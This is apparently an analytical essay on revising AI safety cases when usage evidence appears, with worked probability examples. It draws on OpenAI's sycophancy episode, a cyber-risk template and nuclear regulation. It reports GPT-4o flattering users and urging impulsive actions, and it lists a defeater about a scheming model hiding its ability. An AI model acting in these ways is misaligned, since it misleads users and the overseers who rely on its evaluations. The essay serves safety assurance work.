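The teams have found 23 different hazards between them, so perhaps two are still missing. This estimate assumes the teams search independently. If they tend to miss the same hazards, for example because none of their members has worked in a factory, the estimate will be too low.

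Occasionally, a new hazard doesn't break a premise. The hazard may be too minor to count as significant, so the completeness claim is still true. Or the argument may not depend on a list of hazards. If the company had shown that the assistant never gives anyone instructions or information they could act on, it wouldn't need to know every way a wrong answer could hurt someone, though hardly anyone would buy such an assistant.

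### How monitoring and risk management would classify the findings

Supporters of safety indicators and risk managers agree with Assurance 2.0 about some of the findings:

| Finding | Assurance 2.0 | Monitoring | Risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose requests double to 1 in 4,000 | No relevant doubt | No breach | A log entry at most |
| A summary omits a safety warning | The completeness claim is unsupported | No breach, unless the company measures omitted warnings | A new hazard to assess and control |
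| Dose requests reach 1 in 200 | The claim that tested use represents real use is unsupported | A breach | A known risk above the accepted limit, so the argument needs revision |
| A clinic lets the assistant order tablets | The top claim doesn't cover the clinic | A breach only if an indicator tracks how customers connect the assistant | A change of use that needs its own assessment |

They differ most over the factory's summary. Monitoring might miss it until someone is hurt. A risk manager would deal with the hazard quickly, but might leave the completeness claim unchanged.

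Published lists of defeaters help somewhat to classify new uses. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted defeaters found in 20 years of literature into seven categories. The rise in dosing requests resembles what they call data drift, in which conditions change after engineers have gathered the evidence. The omitted warning could be a missing requirement or an "unknown unknown". They acknowledge that their categories overlap, and their sample included only six safety arguments from ten papers.

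They also studied physical systems such as drones, whose purpose seldom changes. Their category for problems in the operating context includes human error, faults and bad weather, but not people finding a new purpose for the system. Asking an office assistant about warfarin, for example, is a new use but not a human error. Barrett and colleagues come closer to covering new uses by proposing to add "contextual doubt" to Assurance 2.0's kinds of residual doubt, for uncertainties in the outside world that the developer can't control.

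### ChatGPT and personal advice

OpenAI's posts about ChatGPT in 2025 show that real findings can be hard to classify as broken premises or new hazards. The posts describe a review process rather than a safety case, so we have to infer the premises from what the process relied on.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

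Although the update changed the model and not how people used it, OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery that is a nuisance when someone shares a cover letter could be fatal when they share a plan to stop taking medication. The new use made the model's flattery dangerous, much as the factory mechanics' use of summaries made omissions dangerous.

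None of OpenAI's launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The process therefore relied on a completeness claim, that these tests covered the harms serious enough to stop a launch. That claim was false, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and some of its expert testers thought the new model "felt" slightly off. The argument behind a launch decision can therefore omit a hazard that the company's staff already know about.

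A company can test a model on people who perfectly represent its real users and still miss a harm because it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. But people may like a sycophantic model as much as a safe one, or more, so their approval was poor evidence of safety. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

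In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that the company's safeguards were more reliable in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, so the hazard was already known. But the finding undermined the premise that a safeguard which works in a short conversation will also work in a long one.

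Long conversations would be more dangerous even if the safeguards didn't degrade. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 reply in 1,000, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure is:

in 5 replies: 1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

in 300 replies: 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

A company that tested only short conversations could correctly measure the failure rate per reply and still badly underestimate the danger to its heaviest users. If the safeguards also degrade, the actual figure is higher than 26%.

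In October, OpenAI added two subjects to the standard safety tests for its future models. One was emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and the other was mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The tests hadn't existed when OpenAI launched its August model, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results of running them on it afterwards. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

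| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent (existing test) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The August model's self-harm score was a poor predictor of its scores on the new tests. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often the August model failed in ordinary use. Even so, they show that the earlier set of tests was incomplete. OpenAI knew about this gap too, since it was already researching emotional reliance in the spring but hadn't made it part of the release process.

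OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. These rates would break a premise of "at most 1 in 1,000" if it counted users but not if it counted messages, so a usage premise should state what it counts. For emotional attachment, users seem the better choice, because it's people who become attached. In April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had reported 500 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that conversations showing these signs are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially.

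A change in the mix of conversations can also make an average out of date. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Suppose relationships make up a tenth of guidance conversations. The rate for the rest must then be about 7.2%. If relationships grew to three tenths and the model stayed the same, the overall rate would rise:

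0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 7.2% ≈ 12.5%

Nobody would have discovered a new hazard, but the figure of 9% would no longer describe real use.

OpenAI's response to the findings about mental health looks like risk management. Its five steps are to define the problem, measure it, check the approach with outside experts, reduce the risk and continue measuring. None of these steps involves identifying which earlier release decisions relied on the missing tests. But besides adding a safeguard, OpenAI filled the gap in its list of tests by making the new ones standard for later models. It also ran them on the August model, which showed what the original review had missed.

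### The argument that a model can't help cyberattackers

The template by Goemans and colleagues is a harder test because its premises are written down. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Their template shows how a developer could argue that a model, even without safeguards, is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques that people have already observed, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody knows yet. For conventional attacks, the developer tests whether the model gives attackers "uplift", meaning it raises them to a more capable class of attacker. The classes range from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. Nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, so the developer promises to monitor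 for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. The side claim that every attack is either conventional or novel is true by definition, and they give no evidence for it.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and reducing their costs (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). But the attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new, and AI gave typical attackers no new capability (see also the agency's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026).

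Suppose attackers had used a model whose developer relied on the template. The attacks are conventional, so the claim about novel attacks is still true. If no attacker has risen to a higher class, the claim about uplift is true too. Yet the cyber risk may have become unacceptable, because the expected damage also depends on how often people attack:

damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

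Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs £50,000. The expected damage is £5 million a year. At 200,000 attempts it is £100 million, even though no attacker has become more skilful. The uplift tests limit how much the model can improve an attacker's abilities, but nothing in the template limits the number of attempts. The argument must therefore also assume that the model won't greatly increase the number of conventional attacks.

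So a known hazard can break a premise about scale. An engineer who asked only whether the attacks were new would have entered them in the hazard log and left the safety argument unchanged. Asking whether the evidence still represents how the system is used would have revealed the problem, because tests of what one attacker can do don't account for the same attacker trying twenty times as often.

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters that a complete safety case would have to address. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely each was to hold by polling 50 simulated experts, all of them instances of a small OpenAI model. These estimates are closer to informed guesses than to evidence, but they suggest which doubts a developer should take seriously:

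| Defeater | Estimate | Bearing of the 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks do harm before monitoring catches them | 71% | Attacks are faster, but not novel |
| Developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | None |
| Some attack methods stay secret | 69% | None |
| Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly | 66% | None |
| Combined scores miss real-world ability | 68% | None |
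| Evaluators don't know how others have enhanced the model | 62% | Attackers use software that may not have existed at the time of the tests |
| Attackers have better training data than evaluators | 73% | None |
| A scheming model hides its ability | 19% | None |

None of the eight defeaters is about the number of attacks. Goemans and colleagues recognise the gap, but they mention larger-scale and more frequent attacks only as a subject for further research. The template's plans for monitoring and revision are also in the branch about novel attacks, so a developer who followed it literally could watch conventional attacks multiply without having promised to revise anything.

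The defeater about enhancements also concerns usage. The template includes the claim that a model gives no uplift in any "realistic setting", which covers the tools people typically add to the model. The NCSC found attackers using software written to help organisations test their own defences. As such software improves and spreads, the realistic setting changes, and a developer may have to repeat its tests with the new tools even though the model is the same.

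It may be too early to conclude that the premise about scale has failed for a particular model. The NCSC mentioned cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI services, so the attackers may have used another company's model. AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, although if this halved the chance of success in the example, the expected damage would be £50 million, still ten times the original figure. The reported rise was also recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of weaknesses that companies were finding.

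One could also object that cheaper attacks do count as uplift. Goemans and colleagues define attacker classes by budget as well as skill, and a novice has up to $1,000 to spend. If AI lets someone with $1,000 do what used to cost a state-backed group millions, it has arguably raised that person to a higher class. This reading would cover very large cost reductions, but probably not an attacker who does the same things as before twenty times as often.

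In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. In December, however, it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

The claim that the model can't help attackers is false for a model as capable as OpenAI's Astra, so a premise about the number of attacks is no longer the main problem. The developer would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent the model from helping attackers. That argument depends on who has access, how they phrase their requests and how long they keep trying, so new patterns of use can break it in many more ways than an argument from inability, which is supposed to hold whoever uses the model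 and whatever they ask.

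## How much evidence turns a usage report into a defeater?

The company has to find out whether a reported pattern of use is real and whether it gives a reason to doubt a claim in the safety case. An engineer can know exactly which premise a new use would break and still not know whether people use the system that way. The monitoring software may have mistaken one kind of conversation for another. Or the report may be accurate but have no bearing on safety, as when people ask the office assistant for horoscopes. A large sample can show that people ask about doses, but not whether the answers are any good.

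### What monitoring measures and what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". A measured claim describes the evidence, for example that a set of tests exercised a certain portion of the code. A useful claim interprets that evidence, for example that the software contains no unreachable code. Developers have to justify the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

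Suppose the company's monitoring software flags 60 of 20,000 conversations, or 3 in 1,000, as requests for a dose. The useful claim is that more than 1 in 1,000 conversations actually ask for a dose. Whether the flags support that claim depends on how often the software is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a story from the Second World War. American aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour on the engine, although the fuselage had more holes and seemed to need it more. The figures covered only the aircraft that came back, and those with heavy engine damage had not survived.

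The company could make the same mistake if few users complain about doses and it concludes that few answers are dangerous. Someone who took a dangerous dose may be in hospital and unable to complain, or may never have connected the illness with the assistant.

### Weighing sixty flags

To judge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes during the war:

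log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. As with Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, a positive value means the evidence supports the claim, and a negative value means the evidence counts against it.

Let C be the claim that dosing requests have risen to 3 in 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only alternative is that they are still at the premise's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the conversations are independent, the number of flags roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the company expects m flags, the probability of getting exactly k is:

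m^k × e^(−m) / k!

If the software makes no mistakes, the company should expect 20 flags under the premise and 60 after the rise. It got 60, and the ratio of the two probabilities is:

(60 / 20)^60 × e^(20 − 60) ≈ 180 billion

The evidence favours a rise by about 180 billion to 1. Using logarithms to base 10, Good's measure is 11.3.

Now suppose the software catches only 80% of real dosing requests and wrongly flags 0.2% of all other conversations. The expected numbers of flags are:

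at 1 in 1,000: 0.8 × 20 + 0.002 × 19,980 = 55.96

at 3 in 1,000: 0.8 × 60 + 0.002 × 19,940 = 87.88

The same 60 flags now give a very different ratio:

(87.88 / 55.96)^60 × e^(55.96 − 87.88) ≈ 1 / 126

The sixty flags favour the premise by about 126 to 1, which is −2.1 on Good's measure. If requests had not grown, the company should expect close to sixty flags from this software, though that many would be very surprising from perfect software.

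People find this hard to see because they overlook that what they are looking for is rare. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly gives a positive result to 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill, yet people guess 85% on average. Likewise, if the premise is true, only about 16 of the 56 flags the company expects from the monitoring software are real requests.

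The result also depends heavily on the error rate. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations instead of 0.2%, the 60 flags favour a rise by about 480 to 1. To tell these rates apart, the company would have to check thousands of ordinary conversations by hand, since a sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two false flags.

These error rates are invented, and real ones probably differ between topics. Some health questions in the Copilot study were ambiguous, and OpenAI found emotional attachment hard to detect. So a company that has measured how well its software recognises translation requests knows little about how well it recognises dosing requests.

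Someone can read the 60 flagged conversations in an afternoon. If the premise is true, about 17 of them should be real dosing requests, and if the share has risen to 3 in 1,000, about 33 should be. Finding 33 would favour the rise by about 70 to 1, and finding 17 would favour the premise by about 600,000 to 1. These odds assume that the readers make no mistakes and that the software catches 80% of requests, but the reading could still reverse the conclusion drawn from the raw count.

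The company should also check who sent the messages. If one care worker started 25 of the 33 conversations, the conversations are not independent, and the Poisson calculation greatly exaggerates the evidence for a general rise.

### A confirmed rise and a dangerous answer

Good's measure is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on a claim, so it separates what people have just learned from what they already believed. If a manager is 99.9% sure of the dosing premise and new evidence favours a rise by 10 to 1, he should still be about 99% sure of the premise. If he reports only that figure, his colleagues may think the evidence supports the premise when it counts against it.

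Even undisputed evidence that requests have risen doesn't show whether the replies are harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a card example. Learning that a card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but the chance that it is red stays at one half, even though the ace of hearts is red. Likewise, the flags support the combined claim that requests have risen and the replies are harmful, but only because they support the part about requests.

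The rise still breaks the dosing premise, but it would take evidence about the replies themselves to show that harmful ones are common.

A harmless reply can even count against the safety case. Good imagined two worlds that each contain a million other birds. One has 100 black ravens and no white ones, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. If a bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven, we are probably in the second world, where not all ravens are black. Similarly, if a manager picks a conversation at random and finds a good answer about a dose, that is a little reassuring about the quality of the answers. But the manager is also three times as likely to find one if 3 in 1,000 conversations are dosing requests than if 1 in 1,000 are.

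### How one weak component affects the whole case

A usage report may lower confidence in a premise without refuting it. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence the parts of an argument need for the whole to be convincing. They used a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the argument that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This argument has seven components: three claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down, a side claim for the evidence behind each, and a side claim that the three steps are enough.

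Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies the probabilities that the components are true. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that they are false and subtracts the total from 1. If every component has the same probability p, then 95% confidence in the whole requires:

product: p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%

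So each component needs about 99.3% confidence. When Barrett and colleagues tried illustrative values between 60% and 90%, the product was only 17%, and adding up the doubts left no confidence.

Suppose all seven components start at 99.3%, and a usage report then reduces confidence in one of them to 90%:

product: 0.9927^6 × 0.90 ≈ 86.1%

sum of doubts: 1 − (6 × 0.0071 + 0.10) ≈ 85.7%

The developer can't make up for this by improving the other six. Even if they were all certain, confidence in the whole could not exceed 90%.

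Both methods assume that the conclusion holds only if all seven components are true. The product method also assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt this for their own example, because detection, revision and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget. They list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts method too, but that method doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one component is false can never exceed the sum of each component's chance of being false, however closely the components are related.

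Adding any uncertain claim also lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose a formula according to why an argument has several subclaims. If each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, they average the confidence in each part, weighted by its share of the concern or risk. They then multiply that average by the confidence that the parts cover the whole problem and don't overlap.

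The choice of weights matters a great deal for the office assistant. Suppose the company is 99% confident that its answers about ordinary office work are acceptably safe, but only 50% confident about doses, which account for 5 in 1,000 conversations and, because the harm is so severe, half the risk:

weighted by conversations: 0.995 × 99% + 0.005 × 50% ≈ 98.8%

weighted by risk: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%

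Averaging over conversations almost hides the problem. Even the 74.5% figure holds only if the company has found every important use. If repeated surprises leave the company only 70% confident that it has, the overall figure falls to about 52%.

None of these figures can outweigh an open doubt, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can also mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, its engineers were seriously concerned about how its seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can mislead too, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

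Counting doubts is easier to abuse. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that when engineers express confidence as the number of doubts resolved out of the total, no rule determines how much each resolved doubt should add to confidence. A company could turn 4 out of 6 into 14 out of 16 by inventing ten trivial doubts and dismissing them. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for each defeater and how severe its effects could be.

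### Which doubt to investigate first

In the ranking that Barrett and colleagues propose, doubts that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would require the largest changes to the argument or the system if confirmed. Developers rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the doubt is right + impact on confidence) / effort

All three inputs run from 0 to 1, and developers can give each its own weight. Impact means how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the doubt. With equal weights, the doubts in their example score as follows:

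| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks stay undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Pressure keeps staff from shutting the model down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore look into detection first. But impact hardly affects these scores, because the probabilities are roughly ten to twenty times as large as the impact values. Barrett and colleagues notice this and recommend testing how far the ranking depends on the weights.

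Adding probability and impact also seems wrong in principle. Suppose the company is 95% sure that people ask for more horoscopes than it assumed. Refuting that doubt would add nothing to confidence in the assistant's safety, so its impact is 0. Checking it takes an effort of 0.2, so it scores 4.75. A doubt about blood thinners with a probability of 0.1, an impact of 0.5 and an effort of 0.5 scores only 1.2. Multiplying probability by impact would give the horoscope doubt a score of 0 and rank the blood thinner doubt first.

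Even that would leave out how badly someone could get hurt, because impact here measures confidence, not harm. A company with a product on sale should include severity and the number of people who use the assistant each day while the company waits for an answer. Barrett and colleagues make the related point that finding a serious defeater sooner can shorten people's exposure to it.

### False alarms and missed failures

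Under Assurance 2.0, the analyst can reopen the case by recording a doubt when she sees the 60 flags, even though the count supports the premise. If the doubt is what Bloomfield and colleagues call a "false alarm", and the company can refute it by reading 60 conversations, the mistake wastes little effort.

With a threshold, the company decides in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate. Suppose it checks 20,000 conversations a week with the imperfect software. The number of flags that triggers a review determines how often it makes each kind of mistake:

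| Flags that trigger a review | False alarm, if the share is still 1 in 1,000 | Missed rise, if the share is now 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31% of weeks | Less than 0.1% of weeks |
| 70 | 4% of weeks | 2% of weeks |
| 80 | 0.1% of weeks | 19% of weeks |

A threshold of 70 looks like a reasonable compromise, with about two false alarms a year. The company shouldn't use the premise's own limit of 20, because false flags alone would exceed it nearly every week.

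*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* illustrates its method with a self-driving car's detector for traffic cones. Each run without a violation is only weak evidence that the safety claim is true, so it raises confidence a little. A violation lowers confidence at once because it may mean that the claim is false. To avoid overreacting, engineers can require a drop in confidence to last for a minimum period or number of observations before they act on it.

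The method also keeps uncertainty separate from disbelief. After r good observations and s violations, the three values are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A company that has never tested a dosing answer has an uncertainty of 1 and a disbelief of 0. That describes its position better than a single figure of 50%, which could also mean that half of a thousand answers were dangerous. But the cone detector ran in a simulation, where the engineers knew where every cone was. The office company doesn't know which conversations are really requests for a dose, so a sharp penalty for every apparent violation would often result from the software's mistakes.

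The third possible trigger is a material change, as in the EU code, and a real rise in a use may not qualify. With dosing requests at 3 in 1,000, the company calculates that at most 5 in 1,000 replies are harmful. That is exactly the reviewers' limit, so a risk manager could argue that the change is not material. Requiring a material change avoids pointless work when a use is common but harmless. It is a poor test for dosing requests, because the calculation ignores severity and the company can't judge how much the change matters until it knows what the assistant tells people.

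The choice between these triggers depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. The company should investigate if:

P(rise) × cost of missing it > P(no rise) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the analyst initially put the probability of a rise at 50%. After the 60 flags, the odds are 126 to 1 against it, so its probability is about 0.8%. If missing a real rise would cause £1 million worth of harm on average, the expected cost of ignoring the flags is about £7,900. Paying someone to read 60 conversations might cost £500, so the company should read them even though the evidence so far suggests there was no rise.

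When checking takes little effort, it makes sense to let a doubt reopen the safety case even without supporting evidence. Withdrawing an assistant that people rely on would require much stronger evidence. A usage threshold works best for common uses that the company can count reliably. Crossing it should start an investigation, but people should still be able to raise doubts about uses that fall below it.

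### Rare uses that could kill someone

Researchers often wait until a result is statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This threshold limits false alarms but doesn't account for the harm a missed failure could do, so it is the wrong rule for a rare use that could kill someone.

Suppose two users a week ask the assistant about methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients usually take once a week and that can kill them if they take it every day. So few questions are unlikely to push any count of conversations over a threshold. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are dangerous, the company would need about 3,000 consecutive answers with none dangerous. At two a week, that would take nearly 29 years. If 1 in 10 answers is dangerous, about ten users a year would get one while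 the company waited.

A lack of reported injuries is weak evidence too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if people know only that a system has run for some time without a failure, the chance that it will run for as long again without one is only about 50%. Three months without a reported poisoning would therefore give the company little reason to expect another three.

But without waiting for its users, the company can ask the assistant 3,000 questions about methotrexate, varying the wording and including questions from carers and confused patients, and have pharmacists check the answers. Unlike a count of requests, the results would be direct evidence about whether the answers are dangerous, though they depend on how realistic the questions are.

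A single bad answer can also be strong evidence. Suppose the safety case implies that 1 in 10,000 methotrexate answers is dangerous, and a critic suspects that the figure is 1 in 100. If one of the first 100 answers is dangerous, that result is about 37 times as likely under the critic's figure as under the safety case's. A pharmacist should confirm that the answer really was dangerous, but the company should treat the doubt as a serious defeater without waiting for a second dangerous answer.

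## What must happen while the case is open?

A company investigating a doubt about its safety case has to decide whether people can keep using the product in the meantime. Withdrawing the product would be excessive if the doubt came from a counting error, but continuing as before could injure someone if the doubt is well founded. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has the clearest legal procedure for this situation, which applies to the contractors that run its nuclear facilities.

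### Restrict first, then analyse

Each of these facilities has a documented safety analysis, which does much the same job as a safety case. A contractor may learn that the analysis is potentially inadequate, for instance because it describes three pumps and the building has two. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 830.203, which FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces, the contractor must then:

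1. Put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, until it has evaluated the safety of the situation.
2. Notify DOE.
3. Determine whether the problem raises an "unreviewed safety question", and promptly report the result.
4. Submit its evaluation to DOE before removing any restrictions.

The contractor has to act before it knows how serious the problem is. DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) recommends allowing at most seven days to confirm that the analysis may be inadequate, and warns contractors not to delay that decision to work out how inadequate it is. Contractors can ignore unconfirmed opinions, but not a credible reason for concern. A credible reason is more than Assurance 2.0 requires for recording a doubt, but less than a confirmed breach of a safety indicator.

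A facility can be in a safe condition without being shut down. If a contractor doubts its fire protection, it can post people to watch for fires. It can also keep a facility running with damaged equipment if an evaluation shows the equipment will still perform its safety function. The contractor chooses the restrictions without asking DOE first, though DOE can order others.

The guide also addresses the concern that people will not report problems if doing so makes them look bad. Contractors don't have to treat a potential inadequacy as evidence that they did anything wrong, but failing to evaluate one properly could count against them.

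DOE recommends a second week for the third step and, if there is an unreviewed safety question, no more than 30 days for the evaluation. It gives no recommended limit if the facility is in a mode where the problem poses no hazard. A contractor with a strong need to keep operating outside its approved analysis can ask for temporary permission, with extra safeguards and a defined end point. The permission should never last more than 12 months, and a contractor can't use it to start a planned new activity or to get round an earlier refusal.

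### A new type of accident, or a risk the analysis no longer bounds

An analysis bounds a risk if the real situation can't be worse than the one it considered. When a contractor finds that its analysis may not be bounding, it asks six questions about the situation, as if it were proposing that situation as a change to the facility. Could it:

- make an accident in the analysis more likely?
- make the consequences of such an accident worse?
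- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more likely?
- make the consequences of such a malfunction worse?
- create the possibility of a different type of accident?
- create the possibility of a different type of malfunction?

If any answer is "yes", there is an unreviewed safety question, and DOE has to approve how the contractor proceeds. If every answer is "no", the contractor can lift its restrictions after submitting an evaluation that justifies doing so.

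For the office assistant, the answer to the first question would be "yes" if dosing requests rose to 1 in 200. The answer to the fifth would be "yes" for the summary that left out a missing machine guard, because nobody had considered that type of accident. In both cases, the company would have restricted the assistant before answering the questions, so it could protect people without first settling whether the use breaks a premise or adds a hazard.

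DOE doesn't want contractors to hunt for tiny increases in risk, but moving an accident from "unlikely" to "anticipated" would count as an increase. Where the analysis gives a number, the contractor compares the new risk with that number, because it represents the risk DOE approved. This is stricter than the risk manager's approach to the office assistant. At 1 in 500, a risk manager would compare the possible 4 harmful replies per thousand with the reviewers' limit of 5, but a DOE contractor would compare them with the 3 in the approved safety case. DOE's comparison seems better for a usage premise, because the gap between 3 and 5 is there to allow for mistakes nobody has thought of, and a company that uses some of it for dosing has less left for those mistakes.

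Under the guide, a change also raises an unreviewed safety question if the analysis would have to rely on a new safeguard, because the risk would have increased without it. By the same reasoning, a company that has to add a filter for dosing questions should take that as a sign that its safety case needs revising.

The same procedure can apply even if the facility hasn't changed. In an answer to questions about the guide, DOE requires a contractor to follow the procedure if a new estimate of the earthquake hazard is potentially worse than the contractor's analysis allows for. A company is in a similar position when it learns something new about how people use an assistant it hasn't changed.

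### The cracked bricks at Hunterston B

At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, a restriction lasted almost two and a half years. Each of its two reactors had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and the control rods that shut the reactor down. Engineers had long known that radiation would shrink and crack the bricks late in the reactors' lives. If too many cracked, the channels might distort and block the control rods, especially during an earthquake.

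*Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the safety case for Reactor 3 at Hunterston B set two limits on the number of cracked bricks in the core. The operator, EDF, had shown that the core could tolerate 700, and it intended to stay below 350 to leave a margin. The reactor went offline on 9 March 2018, according to The Ferret, and an inspection that month found more than 350 cracked bricks but well below 700. ONR told the BBC that this was a conservative assessment of the inspection results (*Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor*).

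EDF Energy maintained that 350 was a prudent assumption and not the limit of safe operation. That was a reasonable description of the safety case, and a risk manager might have restarted the reactor. But the excess showed that EDF's predictions were wrong, because they hadn't allowed for cracks in one brick causing cracks in its neighbours. Until EDF corrected this, it couldn't reliably predict how soon the core would reach 700. In May, EDF announced that the reactor would stay offline so that it could include the findings in its longer-term safety case. ONR welcomed the decision in *Hunterston B Reactor 3* (2018).

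EDF inspected more of Reactor 3 and added the neighbouring cracks to its model. It also learned from Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks. Reactor 4 ran for about four months under a separate safety case, until its core was in a similar state to Reactor 3's when that reactor was shut down. Inspectors then found that Reactor 4's cracking was within the model's predictions. ONR's independent advisers made their own predictions for Reactor 3, and these agreed well with EDF's.

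The investigation uncovered other faults as well. EDF's earthquake analysis had not properly captured the way the building would rock, and the keys that connect the ends of the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. EDF had to show that the control rods would still go in under these harsher conditions. The main figures changed as follows:

| Reactor 3 | Cracked bricks |
|---|---|
| Old operating limit | 350 |
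| Old tolerance level | 700 |
| Prediction after six more months of operation | 781 |
| Prediction after twelve more months | 943 |
| New tolerance level | 1,331 |

EDF was therefore asking to run the reactor with more cracked bricks than it had previously shown to be tolerable. It had already broken the old limit, but its case for a higher one rested on new evidence about the movement of the control rods, which the limit was meant to protect. A brick with one narrow crack behaves much like an intact brick, so the total number of cracked bricks matters less than the number of badly cracked ones. EDF predicted 49 bricks with two or more cracks and allowed for another 100 during a severe earthquake, while the core could tolerate 300 such bricks.

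ONR had reservations about the argument. Earlier cases had shown some margin beyond the tolerance level, but this one did not, and ONR's specialist thought EDF's method was approaching the limit of what it could justify. In August, ONR (2020) permitted only about six months of operation, after which EDF had to inspect the core again and needed a new safety case to continue. World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation* reports that ONR later allowed each reactor a final period of about six months before EDF removed its fuel.

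These terms put the burden on the operator. If EDF had done no further work, its permission would have run out and the reactor would have stopped. A restriction that expires on a fixed date does the reverse, because the company can resume the risky activity by waiting.

### Waymo's return to the freeway

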